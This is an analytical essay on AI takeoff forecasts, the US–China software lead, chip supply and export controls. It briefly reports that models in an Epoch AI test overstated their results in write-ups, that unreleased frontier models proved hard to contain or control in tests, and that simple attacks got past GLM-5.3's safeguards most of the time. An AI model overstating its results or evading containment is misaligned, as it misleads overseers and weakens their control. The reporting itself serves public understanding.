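OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's results since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use this measure in shared safety standards. OpenAI tested every model on the same set of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

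*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second.

The first rate was unusually low, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI also had unused computing power to put into larger models.

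Much of the sevenfold figure therefore probably comes from comparing a recovery with a stall. The loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the 0.76 model in 2026, and the rate in 2026 was less than three times that average. This is still a large acceleration, but it is much closer to what METR found at Anthropic.

There are also some doubts about the data. The test set is small, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning.

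Scores on broader tests haven't accelerated in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a second index called MCI shows the break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem.

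Even with a perfectly measured loss curve, we couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from software, because training a larger model on more chips also lowers the loss.

### Research that AI still does badly

AI's results are much less impressive when it has to do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and tested whether they could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

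Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two questions that researchers had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study came from a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX, whose researchers recorded their predictions before the runs. A second model, with different agent software, failed in the same ways.

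Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models without internet access try to improve a training process. The models improved it, but none found a fundamentally new method, and every ingredient of the best solutions resembled something in the literature. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

These tests cover few tasks and use models that are several months old. AI companies also have stronger unreleased models and use far more computing power for their own research than outside testers can. But the results don't contradict METR's, because a researcher with good ideas can work several times faster when an AI runs the experiments, even if the AI's own ideas are poor.

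That combination can double the pace of progress but can't by itself cause a software explosion, because people have to keep supplying the ideas. Epoch AI's test is therefore more useful for judging how close full automation is, and METR's assessment for judging how fast research is going now.

### More chips or better software

AI companies use training compute to produce the finished model and research compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, so the extra progress seems to come mostly from better software. But Anthropic may have needed more research compute to develop it.

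Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With the same chips, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. The researchers also have many more ideas to test, so it is worth the company giving them four times the research compute as well, which makes progress four times as fast. AI labour then accounts for 55% of the speedup and the extra chips for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) applies this split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, 36% to extra research compute, and the remaining 20% to other factors.

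Tadepalli bases the split on a model of what a sensible company would do, not on data about what Anthropic did. The model assumes that extra computing power doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more. In reality, Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI labour would account for the full 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. That seems too steep for a company that is adding chips quickly anyway, so the true share is probably between the two figures.

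The table shows how fast progress would be, relative to the old pace, with only AI's contribution to the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | If AI labour accounts for 80% | If AI labour accounts for 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate for Anthropic) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Even these figures are too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because the old pace relied on more chips every year. The evidence that software can speed up on its own is therefore real but modest. Extra research compute would also lower Cotra's estimate, because tripling both labour and research compute would triple software progress without a ninefold increase in labour.

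An AI company could settle most of this by publishing how much computing power it used for experiments each month.

### The newest forecasts

Forecasts have changed a lot within the year. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development around 2032. Ryan Greenblatt, whose equation Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, with each speed-up leading to the next, implies superintelligence within a year. Pachocki thinks many rapid advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

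Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes between full automation coming sooner and progress accelerating once it arrives. He treats the assessment as strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

- Better models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he did before, because two years' worth of progress on the index produced a surprisingly large increase in labour.
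- More labour increases total research effort, even if chips are limited. He has become only slightly more confident about this. The doubling counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power, but chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- More research effort produces better models. He thinks this step is a bit stronger than he did before.

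He concludes that an explosion is still uncertain, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. His second step may justify an even smaller update than he makes, because it relies on METR's finding about training compute, and if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's research compute grew faster at the same time.

The current speed-up is also well short of the 25-fold speed-up in the AI Futures Project's model. Suppose AI labour raises the overall pace to between 1.4 and 1.7 times its old level, chips keep growing at their old rate, and nothing accelerates further. Software would then gain three orders of magnitude in about two and a half to three and a half years, compared with more than six years at the old pace. That would be very fast progress, but a rival would still have time to build new fabs.

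## How long a software lead lasts

A rival with years to build fabs also has years to copy the leader's software. So far, Chinese developers have needed only a few months to match each new American model. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving, and on whether the leader can keep its methods secret and trust its own models.

### The gap between public models

The latest measurement is in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which takes the best open-weight model's score and finds when a closed model that the public could use first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

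A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's files on 4 November, and 53 days when it first let customers use the model on 24 October. At that point Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). It was three points behind the best closed model. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was 11 to 12 points behind six weeks later. However, Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index.

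Average gaps are more reliable than the gap on any one date. Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is four months, or eight points on its index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points, so the gap has not changed much. But a single release can shift the gap a lot. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above October's best models.

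The gap is wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give scores of 162 and 165 for two American models from April and 171 for the best models in October in *The Epoch Brief*, but warn that some scores come from only a few tests. When the American and British governments tested an earlier Kimi model on cyberattacks in July, it scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

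Some of this gap may be deliberate. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot measured the new model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the files.

Public tests probably make Chinese models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, which can raise a model's scores without improving it as much at other tasks.

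### What unreleased models add

During a takeoff, the gap that matters is between the models companies use internally for research. Suppose American companies finish a model three months before they release it, and Chinese companies only one month before. A three-month gap between public releases would then mean a five-month gap between internal models.

American companies probably wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at hacking, only to selected partners. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). A Chinese developer that is behind and needs customers has less reason to wait.

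Comparisons that use only open models, however, could make China look further behind than it is. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best models proprietary. A fair guess for the real gap in general ability is five or six months, but nobody outside the companies can check.

### What a few months are worth

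Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can do, and finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models has doubled every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can do a task that takes a person 12 hours, the best open one can do a seven-hour task. If task length doubled every month instead, the same lag would mean a factor of 21, and the open model could do only a task of about half an hour.

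The table applies the same calculation to three growth rates for effective compute: the early-2025 pace of tenfold a year, double that pace, and the pace in Davidson's reading of *AI 2027*. The last is six orders of magnitude in six months, or a trillionfold a year.

| Growth of effective compute | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
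| Hundredfold a year | 3.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Trillionfold a year | 1,000 times | 1 million times | More than software can probably gain |

At the early-2025 pace, a country six months behind could catch up by training with about three times as many chips. At the pace in *AI 2027*, no realistic number of chips would be enough. But that pace can't last much more than a year if Forethought is right that software can improve by only about 12 orders of magnitude. A follower six months behind on the same path would reach that limit six months after the leader.

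The table assumes that the follower's lag, measured in time, stays constant. The lag would grow if only the leader sped up. METR's analysis of several developers' models suggests that progress since October 2025 has been about 1.4 times as fast as before. If Chinese developers had started three months behind and stayed at the old pace, they would now be about six months behind. They are three or four months behind on public tests, so they must have sped up nearly as much as the Americans.

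### How a lead leaks away

Publishing results is the easiest way to lose a lead. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it included a graph of how the model's results improved with more computation. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world that this announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to make a reasoning model, R1, which was 130 days behind o1 by Raschka's measure.

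Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also shorten a lead. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Distillation saves the follower much of the cost of finding good methods and producing training data. It helps a developer catch up but is unlikely to put it ahead.

The summer of 2026 was a rough test of how much China depends on distillation. Anthropic strengthened its defences, and three American security agencies acted against the practice. For more than two months, Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper models. 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many people concluded China's progress had relied on copying. 佘 considers the later release of Kimi K3.1 Pro a direct counterexample.

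It is only weak evidence against the copying theory. Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the defences improved, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model from July. A Chinese model trained from scratch under the tighter defences would be a better test. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers also use American models to help with their own research. This could be one reason they have kept pace, since a better American assistant speeds up its maker's rivals too.

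Theft could end a software lead much more suddenly. A rival that stole the leader's model files could run the model the same day if it had enough chips. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. Davidson suspects that spying and hacking normally account for only a small part of technology's spread, but says AI may be an exception.

Staff who change employers bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. Hiring should matter less once AI does the research, because employees will know less about how the newest methods work. Davidson and Kokotajlo both expect spying to become much less useful for the same reason.

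Finally, rivals can buy a product and take it apart. Davidson thinks it's unrealistic to stop another country from getting a few chips, phones or robots. But taking apart a chip doesn't show rivals how to build the machine that printed it, so a lead in manufacturing technology is likely to outlast a lead in published algorithms.

### Whether copying speeds up as much as invention

These routes have so far worked at roughly human speed. In his 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that they would stay slow even if AI made invention a hundred times faster. Engineers would still need months to take apart a new product, work out how to make it and change their own production, and by then the product would be obsolete.

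Davidson replied that in an economy growing a hundred times faster, new products would also reach other countries much sooner. He also pointed out that copying is a kind of invention that starts with clues. If AI makes design from scratch a hundred times faster, it would probably speed up copying at least as much.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo pictured people trying to copy a superintelligence, while Davidson assumed that the copiers would also have advanced AI, from China or from American companies. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold for countries with equally good AI. But in *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithms research is going a hundred times faster, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI that matches the best human researchers.

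Suppose people would need two years to copy a new machine, and the leader is inventing at a hundred times the normal speed:

- Without AI, the copiers still need two years, and the leader makes 200 years of normal progress in that time.
- With AI that makes copying ten times faster, they need about ten weeks, and the leader makes 20 years of progress.
- With AI as good as the leader's, they need about a week, and the leader makes two years of progress, the same as it would today.

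Davidson accepted that a six-month gap in such a fast explosion would be much bigger than any US advantage over China in the past 70 years, and that copying might well be too slow. But he thought much would depend on who could use the leader's AI. If two American companies were tied for the lead, competition could push them to sell German firms AI for almost any purpose, including copying American products. A single leading company would refuse if it had invented those products itself. If it had only supplied AI to the American firms that invented them, it would profit from selling to the German copiers too, and Washington would have to step in to stop the sales.

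China's recent record supports Davidson's argument at today's pace of progress, since its developers have kept up while progress accelerated. It is weak evidence about a hundredfold acceleration, because the copiers have had AI nearly as good as the leader's all along. Kokotajlo's argument gets stronger as the gap in ability grows, as it does in the bottom row of the table.

### What it would take to keep a lead

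Davidson thinks stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. The US government would have to block many profitable sales abroad and accept a smaller economy in return for a larger share of the world economy later. Many Americans would dislike making friendly democracies poorer for this purpose.

He sees two ways it could still happen. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The more likely way is for the United States and its allies, which together produce more than half of world output, to extend today's chip export controls and shut out authoritarian countries.

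Anthropic's paper puts the current American lead at several months or more. It argues that ending distillation and tightening controls on chips, including those in foreign data centres, could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. China would then not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030.

If Chinese developers progressed at two-thirds of the American speed, they would fall about ten days further behind each month. Starting four months behind, they would be about a year behind at the end of 2028. To be two years behind by then, they would have to progress at only about a sixth of the American speed. A one-year gap seems possible if the controls work well, but a two-year gap would probably require a software explosion in the United States that China couldn't follow.

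*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses Anthropic of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring evidence against them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from training on its models' answers. The public gap hasn't clearly widened since the paper came out in May, but seven months is too short to judge policies that governments have only partly adopted.

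### When the leader holds back

The leader might also slow down by choice. Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think it is safe to release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think their companies can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

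Keeping a model inside the company helps protect the lead by stopping rivals from distilling it, and the company can still use it for research. But American manufacturers can't use it to design robots or run factories, so the software lead does less for American industry. As Anthropic told Axios, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, either. If researchers have to check everything it does, it will speed up their work less. If the leader stopped development altogether, it would lose a day of its lead for every day its rivals continued, and a real gap of five or six months would be gone in half a year.

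A cautious company can use a lead of a few months to help find security flaws. Anthropic let trusted security teams use Claude Mythos Preview first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that anyone could download it. In their simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

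The delay was useful because the security teams knew what to do. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence controllable. China would face the same problem when its models became that capable, and might slow down too. But Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. They may do more testing than they publish, but an American company can't count on them to wait.

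Anthropic argues that a larger lead would make caution easier, because companies and governments in a close race feel pressure to skip safety work. That is a good reason to want a lead, but time spent on safety can't also be spent building factories. A country that was twelve months ahead and spent ten of them learning to control its AI would begin its industrial expansion only two months ahead.

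## Existing chips and chip factories as the link between software and industry

A software lead is of little use without chips to run the software on. The existing stock of chips limits how fast AI can improve its own software, and once AI can manage factories and direct robots, it also limits how many of them AI can run. New chips come only from chip factories (fabs), which are heavy industry. People who expect software to decide the race are therefore relying on the chips that exist when takeoff begins, while those who expect manufacturing to decide it think the advantage will go to whoever can build the most fabs.

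### Where the computing power is

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022.

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and all other countries 10%. It expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027, but China's seems to have fallen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. On these figures, the American advantage over China has grown from five times to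 about seven.

Some of that change could come from the different methods. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that data on Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers could verify. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which tracks ownership with a single method, also finds that China's share fell. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, or 3% of the world's stock, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Together these make 8 or 9%, close to the customs estimate.

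At the recent pace of progress, having seven times as many chips matters far more than a four-month lead in software. If software efficiency triples every year, four months of progress let the same chips do about 1.4 times as much work. China would have to be about 21 months ahead in software to make up for having a seventh of the chips. In a fast software explosion, the four-month lead would matter more, because software efficiency could grow by several orders of magnitude in that time.

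### How much one project can use

National totals can be misleading during the software phase, because competing American companies divide their chips and repeat each other's experiments, while China might pool most of its own. If China pooled two-thirds of its chips, as the AI Futures Project assumed, it would now have about 7% of the world total in one project, instead of the 10% the AI Futures Project expected. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power but rents some to other companies, including Anthropic. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, although their share is growing. So a pooled Chinese project might match some of the leading American developers today, but it probably wouldn't match one that reached the 15–20% share the AI Futures Project expects.

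Pooling China's chips would also be harder than their total suggests. The stock mixes Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, with Huawei chips that need different software, and its owners have spread it over many sites. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. All the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 would have filled fewer than two data centres the size of Colossus 2.

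These obstacles matter less once AI is running factories. A thousand AI engineers working for a thousand firms don't need to share a data centre, and it matters little which company owns the chips they run on. The size of the largest project therefore matters most while AI is improving itself, and the national total of chips matters more when AI is used in the rest of the economy.

### From a design to a finished chip

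Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips. A fab prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of silicon, and cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A different kind of fab makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor very quickly. In the last step, packaging, a manufacturer joins processor dies and memory into one unit. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips.

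China has plenty of chip designers, but Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that limited manufacturing capacity is a more immediate problem for them than design ability. The designers also have to work within what Chinese fabs can make, so the finished chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. In its September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip this year, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 and a seventh as much as its B300. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

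The main cause is lithography, the printing of circuits with light. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a very short wavelength, which can print very fine lines in one exposure. SMIC can't buy these machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times. This is slower and more expensive, and each extra exposure is another chance for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030.

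SMIC's process is improving. Engineers who took apart a recent Huawei phone chip found that SMIC had packed its circuits more densely than before, though the chip was still much less efficient than foreign rivals (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

Defects are a further problem, especially for large dies. If 70% of SMIC's dies work at the size of a phone chip (137 square millimetres), only about 12% will work at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a machine can print. Huawei therefore gave the Ascend 950 two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, about 35% of those would work, so each wafer would yield nearly three times as much usable silicon as it would with the larger die.

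*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC, the only Chinese company that can make chips of this class for others, used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter. *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (Evertiq, 2026) puts SMIC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at 5.4% in the same quarter, just behind Samsung's 5.9%. That comparison overstates SMIC's position in AI processors, because it counts revenue from every kind of chip, and much of SMIC's recent growth has come from simpler parts, such as controllers.

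### Memory, the tightest limit in 2026

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei even more than SMIC does. The world's leading HBM makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is about two generations behind them and has only just begun making HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia can get 73 times as much usable HBM this year as China's own memory makers can supply to Huawei.

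Huawei has relied on stockpiled foreign HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the remainder this year. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM, another 750,000 with a slower and cheaper kind of memory, and the rest with stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

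SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, puts CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. By then Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would be down to about 11 times. But Nvidia's chips will also do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from just under three times now. As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more.

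China is strongest in packaging. Firms such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Huawei plans to use their skills to make up for SMIC's older process. Huawei wants its 2028 Ascend chip to be four times as fast as this year's, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. The rest has to come mainly from larger dies and more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, which would give it, without EUV, some of the density of a modern process. *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) may turn out to be right for this reason. But Huawei won't use stacking in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia is likely to stack more advanced dies two years earlier.

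### How much each side makes

Epoch AI combines the number of chips with their performance to compare total output.

| Year | Huawei, H100-equivalents | Nvidia, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, with memory from all sources | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, with only Chinese HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 2030, if China's memory industry grows very fast | 12–18 million | About 100 million, if output stops growing in 2028 |

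Nvidia will ship about as much computing power this year as the world had at the end of 2025. American companies have other suppliers too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's own chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

These figures make an early Chinese catch-up look less likely than Fedasiuk's projections do. Part of the difference is that his eightfold American advantage in 2028 counts chips, while Epoch AI counts the work those chips can do. Epoch AI's 2028 estimate is also somewhat low for Huawei because it excludes smuggled memory and slower memory. But even the optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China will make 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, and it still puts Huawei's output that year at less than a fifth of Nvidia's in 2028. China could make very large numbers of chips in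 the early 2030s and still have much less computing power than the United States.

China's disadvantage is likely to be somewhat smaller in running AI workers than in training new models, because running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's when measured by memory speed, compared with 1% when measured by calculating speed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's best chip might even match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, if it costs the assumed $20,000.

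America's production advantage depends on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which a war or blockade could stop. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to such chip shortages as America's. The effect on the AI race would depend on the speed of takeoff. In a one-year takeoff, a blockade would leave the United States with most of the world's existing chips. In a ten-year takeoff, the United States would have to rebuild the industry elsewhere, while China would already have its own chipmaker, SMIC.

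### Electricity to run the chips

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of the year, about twice as much as New York City uses. That is around 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so China needs roughly three times as much electricity for the same computation.

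China can easily supply this power, at least while it has so few chips. Even at 2.1 kilowatts each, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, a small fraction of the power capacity China adds every year. The United States has plenty of chips but is short of power. If Nvidia's 2026 output used power at the world's average rate at the start of the year, it would need about 15 gigawatts, more than all the AI chips in the world were using then. The United States will need less than that, because newer chips are more efficient and Nvidia sells some of them abroad. But Nvidia's output could be four times as large by 2028.

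The difficulty is getting the power quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running its first chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. The paper covers ten countries, but not China. The best projects are much faster, and OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had its first phase running in 13 months. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, whereas doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. Companies will therefore pay a lot for power that is ready sooner, which helps explain why they are building so many gas plants.

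The United States can probably power most of its new chips for the next year or two. In a longer takeoff, a shortage of electricity could limit the United States while a shortage of chips still limits China.

### How long a decision takes to change the stock

Decisions about existing chips take effect fastest. In November 2026 the US government gave foreign data centres 90 days to get a licence if they rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If it refuses the licences and can enforce the rule, the Chinese companies will lose access to that computing power within months, without any change to chip factories.

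Chip exports take longer, mostly for political reasons. The White House announced in December 2025 that it would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, and it eased the licensing rules in January 2026. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended in October, before it stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Substantial sales therefore began six to nine months after the rules changed. After that, a developer still has to install the chips and train a model on them.

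A new chip design takes about two years, judging by the time between Nvidia's generations, and turning a wafer into a finished chip then takes about five months. AI might do the design work much faster, but it couldn't shorten the five months much without changing the factory. More radical designs take longer. Huawei started stacking processor dies in phone chips this year and doesn't expect to do it in AI chips for another four years.

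Building a chip factory takes three to five years in most countries. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. A company that already has trained staff and a building can expand sooner, as CXMT is doing with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A new lithography industry takes the longest to build. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using them in volume around 2019. China should need less time because it knows that EUV works and can hire people who have worked on it. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, and the AI Futures Project's estimates of when China will make good chips in quantity range from the early to the late 2030s.

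| Decision | Time until it changes the chips a country can use | In a one-year takeoff | In a ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off rented computing power | About 3 months | Matters from the start | Matters until the rival has enough chips of its own |
| Allow chip exports | 6–12 months | Mostly too late | Matters in the early years |
| Start a new chip design | 2–3 years | Too late unless AI does it much faster | Time for several generations |
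| Build a fab | 3–5 years | Too late | Time for two rounds of building |
| Create a lithography industry | 5–15 years | Too late | May be ready halfway through, or not at all |

The stock of chips would still grow during a one-year takeoff. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been multiplying by about 2.5 each year. If the total stock grew at that rate, the chips that existed at the start would provide about 40% of its computing power a year later. But the new chips would come from fabs already running, and most would go to companies that had already ordered them. In 2027 or 2028, that would favour the United States even more than the existing stock does.

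Over ten years, the starting stock of chips would hardly matter. Even if the world's computing power doubled only every two years, the original chips would be about 3% of the total by the end. The outcome would depend on who had built the most fabs and how good their machines were. China has shown in many industries that it can build factories quickly, but for chips it first has to learn to make the equipment.

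### What export controls do at each stage

The US government has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and of advanced AI chips since 2022. It has since added controls on memory and on renting chips abroad, while allowing some sales of older chips.

| Stage | What the United States restricts | How China gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Sales of the best chips | Smuggling, and licensed purchases of older chips |
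| Rented computing power | Large rentals to Chinese-owned companies, since November 2026 | Too early to know |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC's production of advanced chips for Chinese customers | A front company in the past, and now SMIC |
| Memory | Sales of HBM | Stockpiles, smuggling and slower kinds of memory |
| Lithography | Sales of EUV machines | Repeated exposures on older machines |
| Packaging | Some tools, but few of those needed for stacking two dies | Ordinary purchases |

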